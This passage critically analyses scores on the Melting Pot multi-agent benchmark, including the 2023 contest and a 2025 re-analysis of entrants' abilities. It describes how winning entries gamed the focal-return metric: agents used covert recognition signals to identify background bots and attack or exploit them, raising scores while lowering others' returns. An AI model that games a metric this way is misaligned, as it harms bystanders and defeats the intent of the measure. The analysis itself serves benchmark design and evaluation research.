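A training return of 0.0 also makes it unclear what the self-interested agents' test scores mean. Agents that have hardly ever eaten an apple have had little chance to learn that apples are worth eating. When the self-interested A3C agents visited the altruistic bots of scenario 0, they only had to eat, yet they earned 91.5, compared with 380.3 for the prosocial A3C agents and 722.6 for the exploiter. Their low return is probably due more to not having learned the game than to difficulty adapting to strangers, but the score doesn't separate the two causes.

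Prosocial agents also did best in *Commons Harvest: Open* and *Commons Harvest: Partnership*. In the 2021 version of *Open*, even accidental restraint helped. Groups made up entirely of random agents earned 30.0 apples each, nearly twice as many as the self-interested populations, because they ate too slowly to strip the patches.

The other exceptions are *Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Stag Hunt*, which is surprising after 2021. Prosocial A3C agents had earned 20.0 per player in training in the first version of *Prisoner's Dilemma*, against 7.1 for the self-interested ones. The tests reversed this:

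| Scenario in the 2021 *Prisoner's Dilemma* | Self-interested A3C | Prosocial A3C |
|---|---|---|
| In training, among themselves | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Visiting unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Visiting grim reciprocators that tolerate one defection | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| Visiting grim reciprocators that tolerate none | 32.9 | 9.1 |

In the last two rows, agents that had learned to defect among themselves earned about four to six times as much as those that had learned to cooperate. This is surprising because, in theory, a visitor does best with grim reciprocators by cooperating, and Leibo and colleagues recommended doing so until near the end of the episode. Perhaps the bots' retaliation spread too slowly to matter much in an episode of 1,000 steps. The prosocial visitors may also have run short of "cooperate" tokens. The scenario was meant to reward reciprocity, so a reader relying on its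 description alone would have expected the cooperators to score higher.

Agapiou and colleagues do not explain why prosocial agents did best in these two games in 2022. The reason may be that the new bots and the added two-player versions of both games make the 2022 tests reward cooperation more reliably. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that did well on the whole suite would have to produce agents that can balance self-interest and concern for the group as circumstances require.

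### Scores since 2022

Researchers still use the games, but often in ways that produce scores that can't be compared with the baselines. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) comes fairly close to the official test. It tests PIP, a method for working with unfamiliar partners, in *Coop Mining* with three of Melting Pot's own bots, which it keeps out of training. PIP did better than the methods it was compared with. But the experiment reduces the game to two players, and the paper says the results can't be compared directly with its results from other benchmarks.

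Two other papers measure different things. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trains small language models to play *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest* in teams of seven and counts the apples they collect. Its *Clean Up* episodes last 150 steps, so they would end before the turn-taking bots in the official scenarios first changed places. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains a single network to act out many personas and uses three Melting Pot games to test whether a character's behaviour can be matched to its assigned persona, not how many points it earns.

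*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* trains on five Melting Pot games and tests on a sixth. This is harder in one respect, because both the rules and the other players are new to the agents, but a low score could come from either.

A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the 2022 results to choose which games to test on. For each of the 37 games that are not zero-sum, it computes how much the baseline algorithms' results varied relative to their mean, then keeps the three games with the least variation and the one with the most. One of the four, *Territory: Inside Out*, is also on the list of failed exploiters. Low variation can mean that a game is equally easy or equally hopeless for every algorithm, and the normalized scores are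 a poor guide to which when the game's reference has failed.

Duque and colleagues did run complete official scenarios, the two for *Commons Harvest: Open*. In both, five focal players share the orchard with two bots that harvest unsustainably. Their method, Advantage Alignment, teaches an agent to treat others well as long as things have gone well between them. It replaces the usual learning signal with

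$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k \right) A^2_t$$

$A^1_t$ is the agent's *advantage* at step $t$, or how much better its action turned out for it than it had expected, and $A^2_t$ is the same for the other player. The sum adds up the agent's past advantages, with less weight on older ones because $\gamma$ is below 1. The weight of the second term is $\beta$. With more than two players, the formula adds together the advantages of all the others.

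Suppose an action leaves the agent 1 point worse off than expected and the other player 1 point better off, and $\beta\gamma = 1$. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the signal is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so the agent learns to take the action. If they add up to −2, the signal is −1 + (−2) × 1 = −3, so the agent learns to avoid it.

Duque and colleagues report normalized scores of 1.78 and 1.48, which can't come from the 2022 min-max scale because its maximum is 1. They say their scale runs from the random agent to an ACB exploiter, but the exploiter in their table scores 0.91 and 0.76, and an agent that defined the top of the scale would score exactly 1. So it is unclear what a score of 1 means.

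Part of the result holds whatever the upper reference was. The random agent scores 0 in both scenarios, so the ratio between two agents' scores is the ratio of their leads over random play. Advantage Alignment's lead was 1.96 times the exploiter's in the first scenario and 1.95 times in the second, a large improvement on the 2022 methods in this one game.

Two details of the procedure are reasons for some caution. Duque and colleagues trained ten agents from different random starting points and reported the best, as the contest's protocol allowed. If results from such runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so an average over runs would probably have been lower. They also trained with five copies of the current agent and two of its earlier versions, the same split as in the tests. The rules permit this, but Melting Pot's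 designers intended the number of strangers to be unknown during training.

In their experiments with $\beta$, most agents trained with it at 0.5 ate apples as fast as they could. At 2, most learned to walk a circuit and eat only some of the apples on each bush, and these agents had the highest group return. The best scores in the official scenarios came from agents trained with $\beta$ at 1, which each guarded a bush, ate from it with moderate restraint and zapped anyone who came near.

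## The 2023 contest: what happened when teams competed for the score

Nobody tried hard to raise Melting Pot scores in the 2022 baseline runs, but a contest in the autumn of 2023 gave researchers a reason to try. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, ran it with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organizers offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing credits for teams that lacked computing power. More than 600 people took part. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Melting Pot Contest* and acknowledge that some of the best entries succeeded in ways the organizers had not wanted.

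### Four games and three phases

Each team entered agents for four games: *Clean Up*, the eight-player *Prisoner's Dilemma*, *Allelopathic Harvest*, and *Territory: Rooms*, a nine-player game about claiming walls. Trivedi and colleagues chose games that they considered varied but solvable, and in which the group does best if its members cooperate in some way. The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | What teams could see | Teams above the best baseline |
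|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | 4 | Scores and the bots' code | 8 of 73 |
| Practice generalization (10 days) | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 20 | Scores only | 8 of 23 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out ones | 80 | Nothing until the results | 8 of 23 |

Teams could submit agents twice a day during the first two phases. For the final, each team picked up to three of its submissions. Only the best one counted, so teams could enter different strategies without lowering their result. The winner entered one version of its *Allelopathic Harvest* policy that favoured red berries and another that favoured green. The final evaluation used 4,080 episodes per submission, although *Beyond the high score* notes that eight of the weaker submissions played only 20 episodes of each scenario.

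The organizers didn't restrict how teams produced their agents. A team could submit a single agent for a game, and the evaluation would fill every focal slot with a copy of it. The random draw of focal players, which penalizes a fixed division of labour, has no effect when there is only one agent to draw. The focal players also all run the same program, which makes it easier for them to recognize one another.

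### How new the final test was

Training on a test scenario is cheating under Melting Pot's usual rules, but contest teams could use the 22 public scenarios however they liked. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, MeltingTeam tried training its agents alongside the public bots, but this slowed training and didn't help much, so the team left it out of its final entry.

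The 51 held-out scenarios were new but closely followed the public ones. Trivedi and colleagues built them from the same classes of scenario and varied details such as the number of focal players and the mix of bots. A team that had learned to handle reciprocators in the public *Clean Up* scenarios could expect to meet them again, perhaps in different numbers. The organizers later wrote that the final scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than they had expected.

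Teams learned a little more from the practice phase. Trivedi and colleagues say they drew its 12 scenarios, three per game, from the full set of 51, so teams had already received scores on nearly a quarter of the final test. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, had described them slightly differently, as new validation scenarios from the same distribution as the final ones. Either way, teams saw only their scores. But with two submissions a day for ten days, a team could try 20 versions of its agents and keep the best. This is especially useful for a hand-written policy, because the team can change one number, such as how long an agent stays at the river, and see whether the score goes up.

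The final therefore tested how each team's agents dealt with new groups of unfamiliar agents whose general behavior the team already knew. This is a weaker test of generalization than one with behavior that nobody on the team had considered. Eight teams beat the best baseline in every phase, so the move to unseen scenarios doesn't seem to have hurt the leading teams much.

### Cooperative intelligence, as defined and as scored

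The organizers wanted to measure *cooperative intelligence*. Trivedi and colleagues define this as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", in many environments and with many kinds of other agents. They took their inspiration from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For social welfare they use the total reward of all $N$ players, including the bots:

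$$w(\pi \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(\pi \mid M)$$

Their formula for cooperative intelligence is

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(M) \mid S)\, dP(S)$$

Here $F$ is a team's method for producing agents (Agapiou and colleagues use the same letter for the substrate factory). Given a substrate $M$, it produces a focal population $F(M)$, and $\bar{R}$ is that population's focal per-capita return in scenario $S$. The integral is a weighted average of these returns, with $P$ determining how much weight each scenario gets. According to AIcrowd, the contest averaged the scenario scores within each game and then averaged the four games. On the public set, this would give each of the three *Allelopathic Harvest* scenarios a weight of 1/12 and each of the nine *Clean Up* scenarios a weight of 1/36.

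Social welfare, $w$, is part of the definition but doesn't appear in the formula for $CI$. The organizers relied on the choice of scenarios to connect $w$ to $CI$. Trivedi and colleagues say they used only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, the organizers had made the stronger claim that agents must cooperate to get a high return.

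Scenario 0 of *Prisoner's Dilemma*, one of the public scenarios, is a counterexample to the stronger claim. A single focal agent joins seven bots that always cooperate. It earns up to 3 points per encounter by cooperating and up to 5 by defecting, though defecting lowers the pair's total. The weaker claim is true if earning 3 points counts as achieving the agent's goals. But the contest ranked teams by their focal agents' earnings, so in this scenario an agent that exploits the bots scores higher than one that cooperates with them.

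*Clean Up* with altruistic bots is different, because leaving the cleaning to them gives the highest total return as well as the highest focal return.

The formula matches the definition only if the behaviour that earns the focal players the most in each scenario is also good for everyone. The organizers required only that some behaviour serve both goals, so a different behaviour could earn the focal players more at the bots' expense.

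### What a score above 1 means

Like Agapiou and colleagues, the organizers rescaled returns before averaging them, but they used a fixed range. According to AIcrowd, the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline in each scenario defined 0 and the best defined 1, and a contestant could score below 0 or above 1. Trivedi and colleagues say that these baselines included the random agent and the exploiter. With a fixed range, one team's entry can't change another team's score.

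The 51 held-out scenarios were new, so Agapiou and colleagues had published no baseline returns for them. The organizers may have run the old baseline agents on the new scenarios or reused ranges from similar published ones. Trivedi and colleagues say they took the best and worst scores from the 2.0 report, but also that the comparison with the published results used "the same scenarios", which makes it more likely that they ran the baselines again. If they reused the old ranges, a score above 1 might just mean that a new scenario was easier than its published counterpart.

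Assuming the baselines did play the new scenarios, an entry that scores above 1 in one of them has beaten every baseline there. An average above 1 is harder to interpret. It is a demanding standard in one respect, because the entry is compared with the best baseline in each scenario, and different baselines do best in different scenarios. But scores have no upper limit, so a few very high ones can make up for many low ones. If the baselines earned between 10 and 20 points in one scenario and an entry earned 60, its score there would be 5. If it scored 0 in three other scenarios, it would still average 1.25 across the four.

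A team could also score above 1 without having a better learning algorithm. The baseline agents were loosely tuned and learned only from the games' own rewards. Many contest teams added their own rewards for things like cleaning the river or planting a certain colour, adjusted their agents to each game, and could study the public bots.

Eight of the 23 teams in the final averaged more than 1.0. The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between them. The organizers also recalculated the results with the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. The ranking stayed the same, but the teams were much closer together, so much of the leaders' advantage may have come from exceptionally high-scoring episodes. Both checks suggest that the ranking is reliable, but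 they don't test whether focal return is a good measure of cooperation.

### The winning entry

The winning team, Marlshmallows, didn't use machine learning. It wrote a separate set of rules by hand for each game.

The winning entry in this contest on cooperative intelligence preferred to defect in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Its agents collect red "defect" tokens when they can see any and green ones otherwise. They then interact with the nearest available player, whether it is a bot or another focal agent.

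The red version of its *Allelopathic Harvest* policy sends agents to the nearest ripe berry. If there is none, they go to the nearest plant that isn't red and turn it red. They also zap any green player that comes within range on the way.

The *Clean Up* policy is more cooperative, at least among the focal agents. They first line up along the western wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others in the line go to eat apples. One cleaner leaves the river if, in the last 20 steps, it has seen no dirt or has seen at least two other players in the water. The other cleaner follows the same rule but must see at least three players. They return to cleaning when they have seen no apples for 3 steps. An agent that didn't reach the wall in time becomes an extra cleaner.

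The agents assign the jobs after the episode has begun, as Leibo and colleagues had recommended, which avoids the main danger of a fixed division of labour. The rule about other players in the water also lets the cleaners leave once enough bots have joined them.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the team's success to repeated refinement. Its members could watch how a policy performed, find its weak points and change the rules. The games were simple enough for people to understand and write good rules for. The organizers think trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated games.

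### Territory: Rooms

In *Territory: Rooms*, the walls are the resource. A player claims a wall by touching it or hitting it with a claiming beam. According to Leibo and colleagues, each claimed wall becomes active after a delay and then gives its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. Players also have a zapping beam, and two hits from it permanently destroy a wall. In most Melting Pot games, a player who is zapped out returns after a while, but here the player is gone for the rest of the episode and others can claim its walls.

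The Marlshmallows agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the claiming beam. Each one watches its neighbours and treats any that don't perform the sequence as bots. An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a second signal for later meetings. When two focal agents first see each other, both fire the claiming beam. Each agent has only eight other players to signal, so the agents treat any player that fires this beam more than eight times as a bot.

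The agents then claim walls that are unclaimed or belong to bots. From step 70, or earlier if a bot enters their area, they also work outside it. They break through walls to reach more walls to claim, and go after any bots they can reach. They stay out of the bots' firing range and take advantage of the delay before a bot can fire again.

### Why attacking strangers raises the score

An invented example shows what the team gained by telling focal players and bots apart. Eight focal players and one bot each hold ten active walls, and each wall earns its holder 0.01 points per step. If nobody attacks for 1,000 steps, each earns 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 points. Now suppose a focal player attacks at the start, destroys two of its victim's walls to get in, and takes over the other eight.

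| What happens | Focal per-capita return | Bot's return | Mean of all nine players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A focal player removes the bot | 110 | 0 | 97.8 |
| A focal player removes another focal player | 97.5 | 100 | 97.8 |

The two attacks do the same damage to the group of nine, but only the attack on the bot raises the score, because the focal players gain eight walls and the bot's loss of 100 points doesn't count. When the victim is a focal player, its loss counts, and the population as a whole has a net loss of two walls.

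Attacking therefore raises the score only if the agents know whom they are attacking. Seven of a focal player's eight possible victims are on its own side. If it attacked one of the eight at random, the score would fall by about 0.9 points on average (a seven-in-eight chance of losing 2.5 and a one-in-eight chance of gaining 10). If the opening sequence lets it identify and attack the bot, the score rises by 10. The gain is larger in visitor mode, where a lone focal player that takes over a neighbour's eight remaining walls raises its return from 100 to 180.

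Trivedi and colleagues describe a video in which two focal agents work together to kill the only bot and then share the territory. They call this coordination within the group that leads to anti-social behaviour. It is also nearly the opposite of cooperating with unfamiliar partners, because the agents target players who don't know the opening sequence, whether those players are peaceful or hostile.

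The public scenarios gave the team little reason to spare anyone. The bots in two of the four *Territory: Rooms* scenarios are aggressors, and those in the other two do nothing. Attacking an aggressor can be self-defence, and an inactive bot never claims a wall, so it has no points to lose. Trivedi and colleagues don't say which kind of bot the agents killed in the video.

### Signals in other entries

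Other teams also had their agents recognize one another by their actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024) describes the second-placed entry, from the team rookie, which combined reinforcement learning with hand-written strategies. In *Territory: Rooms*, its agents first coloured only the middle of the wall on each of four sides to identify themselves to each other, then tried to take over other players' territory. Qin and colleagues thought agents in this game should be "extremely aggressive".

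In *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the team wanted its agents to cooperate with each other and to cooperate less with everyone else, or even defect against them. It made each agent either a cooperator or a defector for as long as that agent was on the map, and stopped the defectors from starting encounters so they would do less harm to their own side. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, the agents were supposed to identify themselves by turning blue, an unpopular colour, once the berries were all one colour. But the team had mixed up red and blue in its image processing and didn't notice until the last day.

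In *Clean Up*, the team monkey_king used a line-up much like the winner's. After 30 steps, its agents count how many teammates have joined the line and divide the work accordingly. With three focal agents, for example, one cleans and two eat. With four or more, one always cleans, one cleans when necessary, and the rest eat. Melting Pot's designers had meant the number of focal players to be unknown, but these agents find it out at the start of the episode.

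Recognizing familiar players isn't necessarily anti-social. In *Clean Up* it helps agents share the work, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the line-up there doesn't necessarily harm anyone. The organizers knew about this kind of problem from the start. They note that the ability to make credible commitments can support peaceful agreements but also coercion, and say they wanted to advance skills that are especially useful for cooperation. Agents that recognize their own side can use that skill for either purpose, and focal return rises in both cases.

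### What happened to the bots

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal and background returns of the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often had low background returns, meaning the bots earned little when playing with those teams' agents. The organizers conclude that these agents had learned or been designed to benefit their own group and didn't cooperate with the bots. They found the problem particularly severe in hard-coded entries.

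All the teams faced the same bots, so comparing the teams' background returns is fairer than looking at one team's alone. But a low background return can have several causes. For example, focal agents may have exploited an unconditional cooperator or defended themselves against an aggressor. The organizers also break the results down by game, but a game can include both kinds of bot, so only a comparison by scenario would separate exploitation from self-defence.

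These findings are hard to reconcile with the organizers' summary of what Melting Pot measures. In the abstract of their report, Trivedi and colleagues write that a population does well when its members are good at cooperating with each other and with strangers, and they conclude that Melting Pot measures cooperative intelligence. The winning agents coordinated well with each other in *Territory: Rooms*, but they treated strangers as targets.

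The top two teams also did very well in some games and very badly in others, which the organizers attributed to overfitting. The winner's weak game was *Prisoner's Dilemma*, where its estimated ability was the lowest of the eight submissions for which Trivedi and colleagues made estimates. This fits its preference for red tokens, which leads focal agents to defect on each other. Overfitting is at best part of the explanation for the runner-up's results. Qin and colleagues blame their poor result in *Allelopathic Harvest* on the colour mix-up.

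### The organizers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues wrote in the conference programme that they wanted to learn what kinds of solutions the current definitions of cooperative intelligence would lead to. In their report, they draw three lessons, about hard-coded policies, how the contest combined scores, and its reliance on a single measure.

On the first, the organizers admit that they had expected agents trained by reinforcement learning not to exploit the difference between focal and background players, and that they hadn't anticipated hand-written policies. But the runner-up used learning and still told the two groups apart. Tess-v1, another team that used learning, gave its agents 1 point for killing a player in *Territory: Rooms* and 0.75 for capturing a wall. By contrast, monkey_king's hand-written agents tried to cooperate in *Prisoner's Dilemma* and switched to defection only after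 others had repeatedly defected on them. A team's goals seem to have mattered at least as much as whether its agents learned. Banning hand-written policies would have removed the winner, but a team could still have rewarded learning agents for attacking strangers.

The second lesson is that the contest should have ranked teams by their results in each game. Trivedi and colleagues say this would have prevented teams from winning by excelling in only a few. They don't specify how to combine the rankings, but averaging the ranks is one possibility. Here are three invented teams:

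| Team | *Territory* | *Clean Up* | *Allelopathic Harvest* | *Prisoner's Dilemma* | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Team A wins on mean score because of its 3.0 in *Territory*, but team B wins on average rank, which limits how much one outstanding result can contribute. Averaging ranks would have hurt the actual winner if enough teams had beaten it in its weaker games. It wouldn't have discouraged attacks on bots, since an entry that gains territory by attacking them still ranks higher in that game.

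The organizers also recommend more varied scenarios. These would have made it riskier to rely on details of the public bots, such as how many players must be in the river before a reciprocator will clean. They would have done less to discourage recognition signals, because any stranger fails to give the right signal, whatever its habits. Indiscriminate attacks would be a bad strategy only if the scenarios included strangers whom the focal players were better off keeping alive. In *Territory: Rooms*, for instance, a bot might protect its neighbours from aggressors.

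The third lesson, to use several measures of social welfare, addresses the problem most directly. None of the four contest games is zero-sum, so Agapiou and colleagues' objection to total reward didn't apply. In the scenario with unconditional cooperators, cooperating would have scored higher on total reward than defecting.

Total reward would have been a weak deterrent in *Territory: Rooms*, though. In the example with nine players, killing the bot lowers the total only from 900 to 880, because most of its walls go to somebody else. If the attacker didn't have to destroy any walls, the total wouldn't fall at all. Trivedi and colleagues mention two alternatives that are much more sensitive to such an attack. *Rawlsian* welfare is the return of the worst-off player, which falls from 100 to 0. *Nash* welfare is the product of the players' returns, so it also falls to 0. Background return would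 show the attack just as clearly.

Any measure the organizers chose would have had to count towards the ranking. Reporting background returns afterwards revealed the problem, but teams competing for prizes had no reason to give up focal return to improve background returns. The organizers would also have had to decide how to treat hostile bots, because a measure that counted harm to every bot equally would penalize agents for removing a hostile one before it could kill anyone else.

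## A 2025 re-analysis: do high scorers have more cooperative ability?

The 2023 contest showed that an entry could earn a high score while its bots did badly. High scorers might still have been better at what cooperation requires, such as returning favours or keeping to a convention. In *Beyond the high score*, Marko Tešić and colleagues (2025) investigate this by inferring the abilities behind each entry's scores. They conclude that some lower-scoring entries had more cooperative ability than higher-scoring ones, and that the top scorers did especially well in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation. All five researchers had also worked on the contest report.

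### Sixteen labels for 51 scenarios

The study relies on *cooperation demands*, yes-or-no labels for whether a scenario calls for a given cooperative ability. Trivedi and colleagues had labelled the 51 held-out scenarios for 16 such demands, including "reciprocity", "forgiveness" and "convention following". Some, such as "visitor", describe the set-up more than an ability. Neither paper explains how the annotators decided whether a scenario had a given demand, or reports whether different annotators would have agreed.

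Tešić and colleagues reduced the 16 labels to seven. "Partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios, as did "teaching" and "sanctioning", so they kept one label from each group, which left 13. They then kept only the labels that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand ought to make a scenario harder. The remaining seven were "visitor", "reciprocity", "convention following", "forgiveness", "teaching", "time pressure" and "prosocial newcomers", which presumably concerns how players treat newcomers. The six dropped at this step must include "resident", "defence" and "flexibility", since the contest report lists these among the original 16.

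The scores come from 26 entries. Eighteen of them played 80 episodes of each scenario, and eight weaker ones played 20. Scores showed no trend from the first episode to the last, so they were averaged over blocks of five episodes. This gave each of the 18 entries 816 scores, 16 per scenario, and each of the weaker entries 204. The researchers fitted their models to 80% of these scores and tested them on the rest.

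The re-analysis applied min-max normalization to the contest scores before fitting, so a score of 1 here is the highest observed score and no longer means "as good as the best baseline".

### Why the average entry scores 1.2

Before this rescaling, the mean score across the 26 entries was about 1.2, which seems odd because only 8 of the contest's 23 teams scored above 1.0.

A change of scale probably isn't the reason. During the contest, AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* announced that the best and worst of the 2.0 baselines would replace the exploiter and the random agent as the ends of the scale. The organizers used the new scale for the final, and Tešić and colleagues describe the same one.

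The two figures are based on different sets of entries. The 26 entries came from only 12 teams, so 11 teams are missing and several others are counted more than once. Teams 1 to 8 supplied 18 entries and teams 9 to 12 supplied the other eight. If the team numbers follow the contest ranking, as they seem to, those 18 entries came from the eight teams that passed 1.0. For example, an average of 1.4 for those 18 and 0.75 for the rest would give 1.2 overall.

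The spread of the scores fits this explanation. The standard deviation between entries was about 0.33, so if the scores followed a bell curve centred on 1.2, about 19 of the 26 would be above 1.0. The figures may also differ slightly because AIcrowd averaged within each game first, while the mean of 1.2 gives every scenario equal weight. The individual contest scores would show whether the explanation is right, but the two papers don't really conflict. The "lower-scoring" entries in this study are probably from the middle of the contest ranking, not the bottom.

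### From abilities to a score

Tešić and colleagues fit a *measurement layout* to each entry, a statistical model that estimates the entry's hidden abilities from its scores and the demands of each scenario. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of possible values for each ability and narrows that range as data come in.

The model has five steps:

1. Each demand $j$ has a matching *ability* $\theta_j$, a number between 0 and 1. The researchers interpret it as the probability that the entry has the ability. Before the data come in, all values are equally likely.
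2. Each entry also has a *base chance* $\rho$, which they describe as its probability of success when a scenario has no demands. The starting assumption favours high values, with a mean of 0.83.
3. For each demand, the *local performance* is the ability if the scenario has that demand and the base chance if it doesn't. With $\delta_{i,j}$ equal to 1 when demand $j$ is present in test block $i$ and 0 otherwise, this is
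$$\lambda_{i,j} = (1 - \delta_{i,j})\,\rho + \delta_{i,j}\,\theta_j$$
4. Multiplying the local performances gives the expected score, $\Lambda_i = \prod_j \lambda_{i,j}$. Because the model multiplies them, a strong ability can't fully make up for a weak one.
5. The *observed score* varies around $\Lambda_i$, following a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve confined to the range from 0 to 1. A further quantity, $\nu$, sets how tightly the scores cluster.

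Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.9, a reciprocity of 0.6 and a forgiveness of 0.5. In a scenario with no demands, all seven local performances are 0.9, so the expected score is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. This doesn't match the description of base chance as the probability of success without demands, which would make the expected score 0.9. A formula that used the base chance once and multiplied it by the abilities a scenario requires would match the description:

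| Demands in the scenario | Formula as published | Base chance used once |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9^7$ = 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Reciprocity | $0.9^6 \times 0.6$ = 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Reciprocity and forgiveness | $0.9^5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5$ = 0.18 | 0.27 |

Limiting the product to the demands that are present wouldn't help, because the base chance would then never affect the score. The calculations below assume that the researchers fitted the formula they printed, which could be checked in their public code.

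Under that formula, the estimated base chances of about 0.74 to 0.85 correspond to expected scores of only 0.12 to 0.33 in scenarios that don't demand cooperation. Tešić and colleagues chose their starting assumption because they expected entries to do well in these scenarios, but it implies an average score there of only 0.42.

Oddly, the formula would also give a perfect cooperator, with all seven abilities at 1 and a base chance of 0.9, an expected score of 1 in a scenario with every demand but 0.48 in one with none. A demand lowers the expected score only if the matching ability is below the base chance.

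### What the ability profiles show

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation, and so exploited a weakness in the contest. Several entries that used learning also had high base chances, so the researchers don't think this was limited to the winner's hand-written rules.

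Some lower-scoring entries had higher ability estimates than some of the leaders for reciprocity, convention following and dealing with newcomers. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure differed little between entries, possibly because few scenarios had those demands.

The abilities' names can be misleading. For example, the winning team's best entry has a visitor ability of 0.97, higher than its base chance of 0.84, so being outnumbered by strangers raised its expected score by 16%. This may reflect the team's attacks on bots in *Territory: Rooms*, which raise the score most for a lone visitor, or success in other games. The visitor ability measures how much an entry earned as a visitor, whether or not it cooperated with its hosts.

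### Does a high base chance mean exploitation?

If one entry scored twice as much as another in every scenario, the published formula would make its base chance and all seven of its abilities about 10% higher, even though it had not specialized in anything. A higher overall score therefore comes almost automatically with a higher base chance, so the link between them is weak evidence that the leaders exploited scenarios without demands.

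A better measure of specialization is how far an entry's expected score falls when a demand is added. Dividing an ability by the base chance gives this effect. The table compares the winner's best entry with one from team 4 and one from team 11, using the published estimates:

| Added demand | Winner's best entry | Team 4 entry | Team 11 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | +16% | −36% | −33% |
| Forgiveness | −4% | −15% | 0% |
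| Teaching | −8% | −21% | +5% |
| Convention following | −32% | −13% | −15% |
| Newcomers | −50% | −29% | −4% |
| Reciprocity | −50% | +3% | 0% |
| Time pressure | −53% | −27% | +2% |

Reciprocity, newcomers and time pressure each cut the winner's expected score by about half. The winner therefore seems to have relied more than the others on scenarios without these demands, although it was the best of the three at coping as a visitor. This is stronger support for the researchers' suspicion about the winner than its base chance is, but it doesn't show that the team set out to exploit the contest, since an entry that was just bad at one game would produce a similar pattern.

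The choice of labels is also a problem, because Tešić and colleagues used the scores of the 18 entries with 80 episodes to select labels that went with lower scores. These entries were therefore bound to do worse, on average, when one of the chosen demands was present. The researchers had already left out six labels with a different pattern, which might have shown the leaders doing better when a scenario called for some other cooperative skill. They say such demands may also represent important abilities, but that they had too little data to include them.

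### When a weaker entry looks more cooperative

The finding that lower scorers had more of some abilities has a similar weakness. Suppose two entries both have an expected score of 0.15 in scenarios whose only demand is reciprocity, but one has a base chance of 0.85 and the other 0.75. Since the formula multiplies by the base chance six times here, the first entry's reciprocity works out to $0.15 / 0.85^6$, or about 0.40, and the second's to $0.15 / 0.75^6$, or about 0.84. The second entry therefore appears to have about twice the reciprocity of the first, although it does equally well with reciprocators and worse elsewhere.

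An entry that did badly in every scenario, with an expected score of 0.01 in each, would still get about 0.52 for every ability. On the researchers' interpretation, it would be slightly more likely than not to have each cooperative ability.

Comparing expected scores avoids this problem. In the next table, each cell gives the estimated ability, followed by the expected score in a scenario with only that demand:

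| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Convention following | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's best | 0.84 | 0.42 → 0.14 | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.14 |
| Team 2 | 0.85 | 0.54 → 0.21 | 0.35 → 0.14 | 0.38 → 0.15 |
| Team 4 | 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.23 | 0.70 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.16 |
| Team 11 | 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.13 | 0.63 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.12 |

The team 11 entry has much higher estimates than the winner for reciprocity and newcomers, but its expected scores are slightly lower. The team 4 entry does better than the winner in reciprocity scenarios, with an expected score of 0.23 compared with 0.14. It also does better than the team 2 entry at convention following. For newcomers, all four entries differ only slightly.

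So part of the researchers' conclusion holds up. A higher overall score didn't guarantee a higher score in scenarios labelled as requiring reciprocity or convention following. The evidence about newcomers is much weaker, and the ability estimates overstate how well the weakest entries compare with the leaders.

### Abilities or games?

No statistical method can separate the effects of labels that always occur together. The estimate for "time pressure" could equally be an estimate for partner choice or ostracism, and the estimate for "teaching" could be for sanctioning. When a label applies to only a few scenarios, its estimate also depends heavily on whatever else those scenarios share.

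Scenarios with the same ability label probably often have the game in common. Trivedi and colleagues list cooperative behaviours that each game might bring out, and they mention teaching only for *Prisoner's Dilemma* and convention following only for *Clean Up* and *Allelopathic Harvest*. The list isn't exhaustive, and the scenario labels may not follow it exactly. But a low estimate for convention following could easily mean that an entry was bad at finding berries or cleaning a river.

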